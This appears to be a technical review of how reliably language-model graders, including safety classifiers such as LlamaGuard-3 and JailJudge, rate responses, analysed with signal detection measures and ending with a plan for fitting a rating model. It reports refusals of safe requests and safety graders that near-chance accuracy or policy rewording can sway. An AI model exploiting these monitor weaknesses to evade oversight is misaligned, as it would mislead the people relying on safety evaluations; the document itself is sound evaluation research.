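A model hosted in the cloud can evidently give different ratings to the same answer even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four graders ten times at that setting on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the grader compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer. Verdicts differed between two runs 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause is rounding error that depends on which other requests the provider's hardware is processing, though Ayyagari did not test this.

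### Why the share of noise differs so much

For a single grader, the share of variance due to noise is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

where σ_w is the standard deviation of a text's ratings across runs and σ_b is the standard deviation of the texts' average ratings. The share can be high because the grader is noisy or because the texts are nearly equal in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Sunkavalli's practice essays varied much more, and variation between repeated calls made up only 7.8% of the variance there. Expressing both studies' standard deviations as a percentage of the scale makes them easier to compare:

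| | Scatter between runs | Spread of texts | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan, answers scored 1 to 10 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 45% |
| Sunkavalli, essays scored 0 to 1,000 | 4.3% | 13.5% | 9% |

The essay figure is 9% here instead of 7.8% because the table leaves out differences between the graders' average levels. For the answers, noise made up 45% of the variance. Changing only one factor at a time, that share would have been about a fifth if the answers had varied as much as the essays, and about a quarter if their scatter had been as small. The answers' narrower range and larger scatter therefore both contribute substantially to the gap between the essays and the answers.

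The scatter for the essays may have been smaller partly because each total is the sum of five scores, so some random errors cancel out, and partly because the temperature was lower, at 0.7. Sunkavalli regraded some essays at temperature 0 and found that sampling had produced between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the grader. Average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so temperature affected these graders' consistency but had little effect on their offsets.

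In Yagubyan's study, lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the share of pairwise verdicts that differed from the grader's own majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining inconsistency may not be random, because the study shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and a grader that favors whichever answer comes first would change its verdict with the order.

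Graders also differ in how consistently they repeat their own judgments when the texts and the task are the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models each judge three times whether news summaries agreed with their sources. Krippendorff's alpha across each model's runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

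Repeatability also depends on what the grader is asked to rate. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) reports that scores from two independent grading passes under identical settings correlated at 0.984 for harmfulness, 0.669 for toxicity and 0.268 for helpfulness. One minus the correlation estimates the share of variance due to noise, which gives about 2%, 33% and 73%. The responses may have differed greatly in harmfulness while being about equally helpful, or the grader may have had a clearer criterion for harm. The harmfulness result is encouraging for safety testing, but it doesn't establish that other safety ratings are as repeatable, since toxicity had a lower correlation than overall response quality (0.716).

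Finally, a coarse scale can hide scatter, because an impression can shift a lot within a wide band without changing the rating. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Llama 70B gave the better and the worse response the same rating in 42.5% of pairs on the 5-point scale and 27.1% on the 10-point scale. Measures of exact agreement are especially hard to compare across scales. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, counts a grader as consistent on a response only if it returns the same whole number from 0 to 100 three times.

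### Reliability statistics and errors that repeat

A reliability coefficient can combine all these influences in one number that looks like a property of the grader. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this with KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the questions in a test rank the people who take it. With K yes-or-no rubric items, it is

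$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where pⱼ is the share of texts that pass item j and s² is the variance of the texts' total scores. Nothing in the formula separates the grader's errors from real differences between the texts.

Zhu wrote 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten rubric items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded them once at a temperature of 1, producing usable verdicts for 180. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the low value is not evidence that the grader was unreliable. In simulations with the grader's actual error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

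The grader's errors had a clear pattern that the coefficient did not capture. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and overlooked only 0.1% of the points they contained. Treating those figures as false-alarm and miss rates gives a d' of about 4.4, which indicates very good discrimination, and a c of about −0.9, which indicates a lenient criterion. The d' estimate is imprecise because there were so few misses, but the bias toward awarding points is clear.

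Errors that repeat can even raise a reliability coefficient. When Zhu scattered errors at random, at the same rates as the real ones, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised it to 0.522. Repeated grading would miss such errors too, since a grader that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, two gradings gave identical scores, so the reliability between runs would have been 1 however bad the scores were.

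Haldar and Hockenmaier similarly found that taking the majority of three runs raised Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy only from 79.4% to 80.6%. If most of the model's errors had been random from run to run, voting should have helped more.

Zhu recommends also grading the same texts with paraphrased instructions, but three paraphrases are too few to estimate the variance due to wording reliably. In simulations of a grader whose grades never vary under a fixed prompt, the estimate averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183 across simulated studies. A narrow range of texts can also lower the marginal reliability that Choi and colleagues used, so a grader could fall below their cut-off of 0.70 without being weak.

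### From scatter to criteria

Suppose a grader rates one text many times and gives it an 8 in 16% of runs, a 9 in 68% and a 10 in 16%. At least three different graders would produce these ratings:

- The criteria are fixed one unit below and one unit above the text's mean impression, and the impression varies with a standard deviation of 1.
- The impression never varies, and the two criteria move up and down together with a standard deviation of 1.
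- The impression never varies, and the two criteria vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 0.85 below and above the impression, and the grader follows Rule 1 when they cross.

More runs would give more precise estimates of the three percentages but would not help decide between these explanations. The same is true of every summary statistic in the studies above, whether standard deviation, flip rate or intraclass correlation.

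*Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making* notes the same ambiguity in conventional experiments on human perception. *Forgetting in visual working memory* avoids it by assuming fixed criteria when it estimates people's internal noise from how often they repeat a confidence rating.

Ratings change mostly on close calls, but this doesn't show that the criteria are noisy, because all three explanations predict it. A small movement of either the impression or the criterion changes a rating only when the two are close. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on Arena-Hard differed between two runs 4.9% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed.

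Stable average scores rule out a large shift that affects every text in a run. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in conversations with images, repeated its grading three times and found that average safety scores barely moved. But individual outcomes can change much more than the average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning Arena-Hard's grader unchanged moved the overall score by about a point but altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Independent changes could easily produce this result. With 500 prompts, 106 outcomes that each moved by half a win in a random direction would typically shift the total by about one percentage point. If all the criteria had moved together for the whole run, the changes would have gone mostly one way and added up. But a shift that varies independently from call to call would cancel out in the average, just as noise in the impression does.

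To learn more from repeated ratings, an analyst needs the distribution of ratings for each text, with texts spread along the whole scale. These distributions could show whether ratings vary more around one boundary than around the others, although noise common to all boundaries would remain ambiguous, as the identification results showed. Yagubyan, Dalerci and colleagues, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* all report summaries instead. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had graders score each solution to a mathematics problem 64 times, but it averages those scores. Its histograms pool all the solutions, which mixes the scatter in each solution's scores with the differences between solutions.

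Some of the missing distributions could be recovered from released data. Yagubyan's data should include 5,800 individual scores, 50 for each answer from each grader. The answers averaged above 9, so these scores can provide little evidence about any boundary below the top few. Sunkavalli's released scores cover a much wider range of quality, but most essays have only three scores from each grader.

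When a grader answers without first writing an explanation, its token probabilities would give the distributions without repeated sampling. However, a text with probabilities of 16%, 68% and 16% would still fit all three of the graders described above.

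## Whether safety ratings change through discrimination or through criteria

Repeated gradings show how consistent a grader is, but not how often it is right. To measure the grader's hits and false alarms, a team needs texts whose harm level is known from another source.

### Texts of known harm level

Reference labels usually come from people. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labeled 112 responses as unsafe and 88 as safe, without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 93% of these labels. It missed 13 unsafe responses and raised one false alarm, which gives a d' of about 3.5 and a criterion c of about 0.5. The grader therefore separates safe from unsafe responses very well but leans toward rating responses safe, a bias that can't be seen from the agreement rate alone. Both estimates are rough, because one more false alarm would change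 them noticeably.

Small samples make it hard to tell a criterion shift from a change in discrimination. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision model that judges building damage, counts a change as a pure criterion shift if the criterion c moves by more than 0.10 and discrimination d' by no more than 0.10. Suppose a team compares two prompts using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts for each, and d' is 1.5 with a neutral criterion. The difference in d' then has a standard error of about 0.28, far too large to apply that rule. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,100 texts of each kind per prompt, or somewhat fewer if the model grades the same texts under both prompts and tends to make the same mistakes.

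### Prompts that mostly move the criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models requests that benchmarks had labeled safe or unsafe. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, and counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. The average criterion, c, was 0.55 under prompts that encouraged answering and 0.30 under prompts that encouraged refusing, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. Differences in discriminability, d', were less consistent across models, and the largest they highlight is between d' values of 2.25 and 2.46.

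A gap of 0.21 in d' matters less than one of 0.25 in c, because a shift of 0.25 in c moves the z-scores of both hits and false alarms by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d' alone moves each by only about 0.1. More specific instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, but d' hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). The study measured refusals, not ratings, but its results suggest that a team shouldn't expect a more detailed prompt to improve a grader's discrimination.

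*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that decided whether to label texts "AI". Attempts to bias their answers reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where no condition was saturated, but moved d' in only three of them. But across all 72 comparisons, d' changed by more than chance would explain in 28, so the separation between discrimination and criterion was only approximate.

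A team can also construct texts whose correct verdict it already knows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five graders audit restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with a detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly checked each requirement. As the accounts grew more detailed, overall accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The pooled d' stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The graders rejected more readily, and because they already caught nearly every bad recommendation, the extra rejections were of good ones.

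The result is less clear for Qwen3-Next-80B, the grader that changed most, than in the pooled figures. Its false alarms rose from 58% to 96% and its c fell from −1.29 to −2.05. Those numbers imply that d' fell from 2.2 to 0.7, although Chen and colleagues say that it did not collapse. The drop may be an artifact, since this grader evidently rejected all 57 bad recommendations in both conditions. If d' had stayed at 2.2, the hit rate would have risen from about 99% to 99.995%, a change too small to detect with 57 judgments. A useful set of labeled texts therefore has to include harmful ones that the grader sometimes misses.

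### Verdicts that flip when the policy changes

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave the grader the same records of AI agents carrying out tasks but changed the safety policy in its prompt. Under the strict policy, agents "must not" do certain things, and the grader should answer "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient policy, agents should "avoid" the same things, and the grader should lean toward "safe" in borderline cases.

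Weng and colleagues also rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, for instance by moving an exception from the middle of a clause to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they reran the same prompt.

| Grader | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Changes toward "unsafe" | Excess changes when the exception moved |
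|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 0 of 141 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1 of 123 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 0 of 118 | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 0 of 70 | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 0 of 64 | 6.4% |

In Weng and colleagues' study, changing the policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, while moving an exception added 6% to 9% for the three graders most affected. These figures don't support their conclusion that graders react to real policy changes and to rewrites that keep the policy's meaning "with comparable strength". The rewrites still matter when comparing two models that differ by a few points. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest grader, showed no excess changes.

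The strict-to-lenient results look like criterion shifts because a grader that raises its criterion should change verdicts only from "unsafe" to "safe". Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, seems to have caused a smaller shift the other way. Of the 43 verdicts that changed across the four smaller graders, 35 went from "safe" to "unsafe", but some of these changes would have occurred on an identical rerun.

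Moving an exception may change a grader's impression of a record rather than the grader's criterion. In one record, an agent republished copyrighted public-health content. DeepSeek-V3.2 called this safe under one rewrite, describing it as routine retrieval for educational purposes. With the exception at the front, it called the same record unsafe because the agent had not verified that it was authorized to share the content. This interpretation assumes that the grader's explanations are a fair guide to why its rating changed.

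Even perfectly one-directional changes can't show that discrimination stayed the same. Suppose a grader judges 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts under a strict policy and then a lenient one:

| Policy | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | d' | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 60 | 1.4 | |
| Lenient, after a criterion shift | 67 | 17 | 1.4 | 71, all to "safe" |
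| Lenient, after losing all discrimination | 42 | 42 | 0 | 71, all to "safe" |

Without labels, the last two rows look identical. Weng and colleagues avoided measuring accuracy because human labels can be wrong on ambiguous cases, but they did use labels to pick out clear cases, where human verdicts were the same under a strict and a lenient standard. Switching policies still changed between 30% and 68% of the four smaller graders' verdicts on these cases. If the human verdict holds for both policies, one of the two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2, which changed 68%, could then have averaged at most 66% accuracy on clear cases across the two policies. Either its criterion moved much further than people's did, or its discrimination suffered. Weng and colleagues released every response, so anyone could determine which by computing hits and false alarms under each policy.

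### Graders that a better cutoff can't rescue

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents the strongest evidence of poor discrimination in safety graders. People rated 6,642 responses to harmful requests on a five-point scale, and ratings of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a HarmBench classifier, all built or trained to judge safety, then graded the responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of their accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

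Accuracy depended on both the request and the model that wrote the response. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for those from Gemma-27B. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests on which the graders did best raised average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures).

The study also measured AUC to find out whether badly placed cutoffs were to blame. JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across sets of Llama-3.1-8B's responses. If the impressions are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a d' of 0.51, and even the best cutoff would classify only 60% of a balanced set correctly. Averaging the graders' scores didn't help much either, because the graders tended to make the same mistakes. When the other graders were all wrong about a response, the remaining one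 was usually wrong too.

These figures probably understate how well the graders would do on ordinary data. People labeled only responses that another tool, StrongREJECT, had flagged, and they judged 22% of them harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) This filter removed most of the obviously harmless responses, which are the easiest to grade.

Suppose a filter and a second grader both have a d' of 1.5, and their impressions of equally harmful texts correlate at 0.8. If the filter's criterion is at the midpoint, the second grader's AUC is 0.86 on all texts but about 0.75 on those that pass the filter. Such a filter could explain part of the poor result, and a stricter one would have a larger effect.

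*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Moving probes between 20 subject domains barely changed their average AUC, which went from 0.952 to 0.943. But a cutoff set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain produced a rate of 26% or more in the worst twentieth of cases in other domains. These probes mainly needed a new cutoff for each domain, whereas no cutoff would have made JailJudge accurate on the responses above.

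### One grader, two models

Teams often use a grader only to compare models, hoping that its errors will cancel out. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *When No Benchmark Exists* for SimpleAudit, a tool that scores models for safety without human labels. They expect a grader's offset to shrink when a team reports the difference between two models' scores, but they did not measure how much it shrinks.

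For the share of outputs flagged, a criterion shift does not cancel. Suppose a grader's impressions of model A's outputs have a mean of 0.5 and those of model B's outputs have a mean of 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 1:

| Criterion | Model A flagged | Model B flagged | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 7% | 16% | 9 points | 2.4 |

Neither model has changed, and the grader treats both alike. Yet a reader might conclude from the gap that the models had become more similar, and from the ratio that they had become less similar. The difference between the z-scores of the two shares is 0.5 in both rows, so it is a better measure if the two spreads are equal. If they aren't, even the ranking of the models can change with the criterion. With a standard deviation of 2 for model A, the grader flags 45% of A's outputs and 60% of B's at the lower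 criterion, but 23% of A's and 16% of B's at the higher one.

SimpleAudit averages scores on a five-level scale, which should make it less sensitive to any single criterion. But differences between models can still vanish when ratings pile up at one end. This happened when Gautam and colleagues used a very strong model to question the models under test. Its questions pushed even the safe models' scores toward the bottom of the scale.

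Gautam and colleagues compared safe models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been disabled, instead of using labels. Scores for whole test runs separated the two kinds of model with an AUC of at least 0.89 when the graders and questioners were reasonably capable. But each score was an average over eight scenarios, which reduces noise. If the eight scores varied independently, an AUC of 0.89 for runs would require an AUC of only about 0.67 for single transcripts. This result therefore supports using the tool to compare models, but not to decide whether a particular transcript is harmful.

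A comparison between two models is even less reliable if the grader judges one model's outputs more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026) examined this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using graders that marked exam answers. When Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (Youden's J) was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for another. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could even reverse the sign of the difference between them. However, J depends on the criterion as well as on discrimination. In this report's first worked example, the criterion shift alone lowers J from 0.55 to 0.49.

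### Errors in the human labels

Human labelers have criteria of their own. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, while a Gemini grader marked 163. The published agreement rates are enough to work out how the grader scores against each person:

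| Labels from | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 86% | 2.8% | 2.98 | 0.42 |
| Second annotator | 91% | 7.3% | 2.81 | 0.05 |

Both rows use the same grader verdicts. Measured against the first person's labels, the grader is reluctant to flag; measured against the second's, it is almost neutral, while d' differs little. A grader's criterion is therefore always relative to someone else's, just as the hate-speech offsets were relative to the median human.

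Random labeling mistakes mainly lower d', and they may be common in existing datasets. When annotators relabeled prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they agreed with the original labels on only 72.5%. Labels changed from safe to harmful on 15.2% of the prompts and from harmful to safe on 12.3%, so a difference in overall strictness can't explain most of the disagreement. Some of these prompts may also have had more than one defensible label.

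Suppose a grader's true d' is 3 and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong. With a neutral criterion, its measured d' is 2.0. If the criterion then rises to the average impression of harmful text, the measured d' falls to 1.5, although the true d' is still 3. The mislabeled texts keep the measured false-alarm rate from falling as far as it should. Label errors can therefore make a pure criterion shift look partly like a loss of discrimination.

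Mistakes in the labels can also be systematic. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators who filed each conversation under a single category of harm when several applied. A grader that correctly applied every category would appear to raise false alarms when compared with such labels. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* raise a related problem because they recorded whether a model had complied with a request, even if its answer was wrong and useless. A grader that looked for usable harmful information would disagree with many of these labels, which would lower its AUC even if it recognized such information well.

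### Recalibrating or replacing the grader

If only the criteria have moved, the team can keep the grader and recalibrate it. The safest method is to choose a new cutoff for the existing ratings, such as 6 instead of 7, because this can't change how well the grader tells texts apart, while rewording the prompt might. A grader that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no other cutoff to choose, but the team can set one on its token probabilities if it can see them.

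The best cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the most detailed accounts eliminated the few remaining misses but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. By their calculation, this trade would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

A team can also leave the cutoff alone and correct the published rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from 1978 for this. If F is the share of outputs that the grader flags, the estimated share that is truly harmful is

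$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{F - FA}{H - FA}$$

In the first worked example, where 30% of the texts were harmful, the formula gives the correct answer before and after the criterion shift if the hit and false-alarm rates are up to date. If the team keeps using the old rates after the shift, the formula gives about 5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 25%. A team should therefore measure both rates again whenever it changes the grader or its prompt.

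If discrimination has fallen, the team needs a better grader or better information for the existing one. Chen and colleagues tried the second approach by labeling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described. With the most elaborate accounts, this cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. The published figures imply that its d' rose from 0.7 to 2.0, although the hit rate was again too close to 100% for a precise estimate.

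The correction formula helps little when a grader discriminates poorly. In the worked example of lost discrimination, the hit rate is 32% and the false-alarm rate is 23%, so the formula divides by their difference, only 0.09. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of about 11 points in the estimated share of harmful outputs.

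## How the corrected law could be tested on a safety grader

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fit of the corrected law to a language-model grader. The closest studies use models without criterion noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fits fixed, ordered thresholds for each prompt, and Cong and colleagues fit a many-facet Rasch model. Testing the corrected law is feasible, but the test would have to be large. Simulated rating experiments with known true parameters give a rough idea of how large.

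### How many gradings the test needs

In 2010, Kochanski and Rosner simulated judges that followed one of three models: the corrected law, the fixed-criterion model, or the complementary model in which only the criteria vary. Each experiment had six stimuli, ten ratings, and 200, 500 or 1,000 trials per stimulus. Fitting the model that had generated the data recovered the parameters well. Across the nine data sets, only three of the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value, about as many as expected by chance.

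They then fitted the fixed-criterion model to the data from the corrected law. Its predicted proportions were typically off by 0.022 to 0.030, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for the correct model. The correct model's error fell steadily as the number of trials rose, while the fixed-criterion model's error was about the same at 1,000 trials as at 500. However, all three comparisons used the same set of true parameters, so we can't tell from them how often the fixed-criterion model would fail.

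The 2016 simulations by Rosner and Kochanski used 70 sets of parameters, with five stimuli and ten ratings. They chose between models by AICc and then repeated the failures with ten times as many trials:

| Question | Correct at 400 trials per stimulus | Failures repeated at 4,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision rule or pair of rules did the judge use? | 37 of 60 | 18 of 23 reversed |
| Do the criteria vary, when they really do? | 66 of 70 | 4 of 4 reversed |
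| Are the criteria fixed, when they really are? | 20 of 20 | |
| Do the impressions vary, when they really do? | 64 of 70 | 6 of 6 reversed |

The second row compares the corrected law with the fixed-criterion model that allows unequal spreads, and the last row compares it with the complementary model that also allows unequal spreads. Rosner and Kochanski repeated only the failures, so we don't know how many of the 37 successes in the first row would have remained successes at 4,000 trials.

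Detecting criterion noise in a real grader may be harder than these figures suggest. The fixed-criterion model explained at least 95% of the variance in only 14 of the 70 simulated data sets with varying criteria, but in all five human data sets that Rosner and Kochanski analyzed. Relative to the impressions, the simulated criteria were evidently much noisier than the human listeners' criteria.

The number of gradings needed to detect criterion noise depends strongly on how large the noise is. Suppose that two harm levels lie 1.5 standard deviations apart and that only the criterion between 6 and 7 is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At that cutoff, d' falls from 1.5 to 1.34. With 400 gradings of each level, the standard error of d' is about 0.10, so the dip could easily be chance. With 4,000, it is about 0.03, and the dip is obvious. But if the criterion's standard deviation is only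 0.25, d' falls by just 0.045, and the dip would reach three standard errors only with about 17,000 gradings of each level. A fit to all the harm levels would need somewhat fewer.

Rosner and Kochanski recommend "simulation before experimentation". A team could grade 400 texts at each harm level and fit both models to the grades. It would then simulate increasingly large experiments from each fitted model until AICc reliably identified the model that had produced the data. Existing ratings could also serve as a pilot, with no new grading needed. Sorting the 1,600 news summaries in Cong and colleagues' study into five groups by their human ratings would give 320 five-point ratings per group from each language model on each dimension, though these ratings concern quality rather than harm.

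### Choosing the texts

With a 10-point scale, five harm levels provide more than enough proportions to estimate the parameters. People should assign the levels, not the grader under test. For example, a team could sort the comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus by hatefulness and draw 4,000 from each of five narrow bands. Testing a grader of weapons advice would require a different collection, and labeling 20,000 such texts would probably cost much more than grading them.

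The grader also has to respond differently to the five levels. Dong and colleagues asked language models whether using a tool was wise in situations where a rule scored how much the tool would help, from −3 to 3. In 19 of the 21 models whose criteria they could measure well, the share of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was nearly flat on either side. A harm grader that behaved like this would reduce the five levels to two, too few to fit the corrected law. The pilot should therefore check that average ratings rise from each level to the next.

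It may be tempting to choose ten texts per level and grade each one 400 times. For K texts with r runs each, the variance of a level's average impression is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{ext}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kr}$$

where σ_ext² is the variance between texts at the same harm level and σ_w² is the variance between runs on one text. More runs reduce only the second term. If the two variances are equal, 4,000 gradings of ten texts determine the average about as precisely as single gradings of 20 different texts.

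A small set of texts would also bias the choice of model. The impressions of ten texts form ten clusters instead of one smooth normal curve. With thousands of runs, a flexible model could fit those clusters by adding noise to the criteria, and AICc would count every run as new evidence for that model. Fitting a separate mean and standard deviation for each text would avoid this problem, but the result would apply only to those texts.

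Ayyagari found a similar limit when ranking ten models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. In each ranking, four to six of the nine pairs of neighboring models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts. A perfectly repeatable grader would have had the same problem.

The main experiment should therefore use 4,000 different texts at each level and grade each one once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which analyzes the sources of error in benchmarks scored by language models, points out that a design with a single run can't measure its own noise, and uses three runs. Grading 500 of the texts at each level twice more would add 5,000 gradings and show how much of the spread comes from differences between runs. To find out whether other graders have the same kind of noise, the team would have to repeat the experiment with several graders.

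### Collecting the ratings

The team should keep the prompt, model version, temperature, output format and provider the same throughout the test. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) points out that a reported score reflects a whole measurement pipeline. In Ayyagari's study, the software couldn't read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts until Ayyagari enforced a fixed output format, and the provider withdrew an older Gemini model before the study was finished. If unreadable answers are more common for borderline texts, discarding them will distort the middle of the scale.

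The team should grade each text in a separate call, in random order, and alternate between conditions so that an unannounced update to the model affects all of them equally. It should use its normal temperature, but the texts it grades three times need a temperature above 0, or there will be little variation to measure.

The next step is to check that successive ratings are independent. Rosner and Kochanski used partial autocorrelations for gaps of up to ten trials. These measure how strongly a rating is related to an earlier one after accounting for the ratings in between. They tolerated small values around the 95% limit. With 20,000 gradings, that limit is only about 0.014, so even a trivial correlation could exceed it, and the size of a correlation matters more than its statistical significance. A correlation of 0.2, like the one in their worst set of human data, would be a good reason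 to stop and look for the cause.

### Fitting the models

For any set of parameters, the equations of the corrected law give the probability of each rating at each harm level. If n_hi is the number of texts at level h that received a rating of i, the log likelihood is

$$\log L = \sum_h \sum_i n_{hi} \log P(R = i \mid h)$$

The computer searches for the parameters that maximize the log likelihood. It can calculate the rating probabilities by numerical integration, or estimate them by simulating many impressions and sets of criteria, applying the decision rule, and counting the ratings. Simulation is easier to program but works badly for rare ratings. If a rating never occurs in the simulated draws, its estimated probability is zero, and a single real instance of it makes the log likelihood minus infinity.

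Integration can cause a less obvious problem by creating false peaks in the likelihood. Rosner and Kochanski's program starts each integral with large steps and reduces them until the estimated error is small enough. Suppose the search gradually raises one criterion's standard deviation from 0.112 to 0.113 to 0.114. The likelihood should change smoothly, but at some point the program may switch to a different step size, and the calculated value will jump slightly. If the jump goes against the trend, it creates a small peak where the search can stop before reaching the best solution. In the negative log likelihood, which many programs minimize, these peaks are false minima. The program nests one integral inside another and repeats the calculation for every cell of the data, so many such jumps can occur.

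Rosner and Kochanski tested this explanation by comparing repeated searches from different starting points. The fixed-criterion model needs no numerical integration, so its searches should have ended closer together, and they did in 19 of 20 cases.

A grid with a fixed step size would avoid the jumps if the steps were small compared with every standard deviation. The team should still start from several points, as Rosner and Kochanski did with four for each simulated data set, because the likelihood might also have real local peaks. In their fits of the general model, the best and worst of the four log likelihoods differed by about 0.05% on average. Even a difference that small can matter, because the log likelihood of 20,000 ratings could easily be around −30,000, and 0.05% of that is 15 units.

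Such a difference would be large enough to change the result of the model comparison. AICc is

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

where k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of ratings. With five levels and ten ratings, the corrected law with a mixture of rules has 28 parameters and the fixed-criterion model has 17. The last term is tiny when n is 20,000, so the corrected law must raise the log likelihood by more than 11 units to win. The different starting points should agree to within about one unit before anyone relies on the comparison.

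Kochanski and Rosner's 2010 program also added a penalty of 0.1/σ for each standard deviation, to keep small values from slowing down the integration. A criterion with a standard deviation of 0.01 would receive a penalty of 10 units. The team should leave this penalty out of the AICc, because it would penalize nearly fixed criteria in a test of whether the criteria are fixed.

Rosner and Kochanski suggest first comparing the corrected law, with all three rules, against the fixed-criterion model with unequal spreads. If the corrected law does better, they suggest trying it with fewer rules and then trying the complementary model. If the fixed-criterion model does better, they conclude that the criterion variances must be zero. That conclusion is too strong, because the fixed-criterion model also did better in four of their own simulations with noisy criteria at 400 trials.

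If the impressions at each harm level are skewed, the corrected law could also fit better than a model that assumes normal impressions simply because its extra parameters capture the skew. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has fixed criteria and a mixture of two normal curves at each level. That model has 32 parameters, still fewer than the 45 independent proportions in the data.

Finally, the team should test the fitted models on texts left out of the fitting, perhaps a fifth of the total. Every grading of a text has to go in the same group, or the models will be tested on texts they have already seen. Including a few texts from a different source would show whether the result depends on the original collection.

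### Conditions that should change one thing

A good fit to one set of ratings is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of what happens when the team changes something. Five changes would be useful:

- **A stricter policy** should move the criteria and leave the impressions alone. Earlier results suggest it will do so only approximately. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of refusals, the type of system prompt accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but also for 8.0% of the variation in d'. The strict and lenient policies should have the same layout, because Weng and colleagues found that merely moving an exception changed some verdicts.
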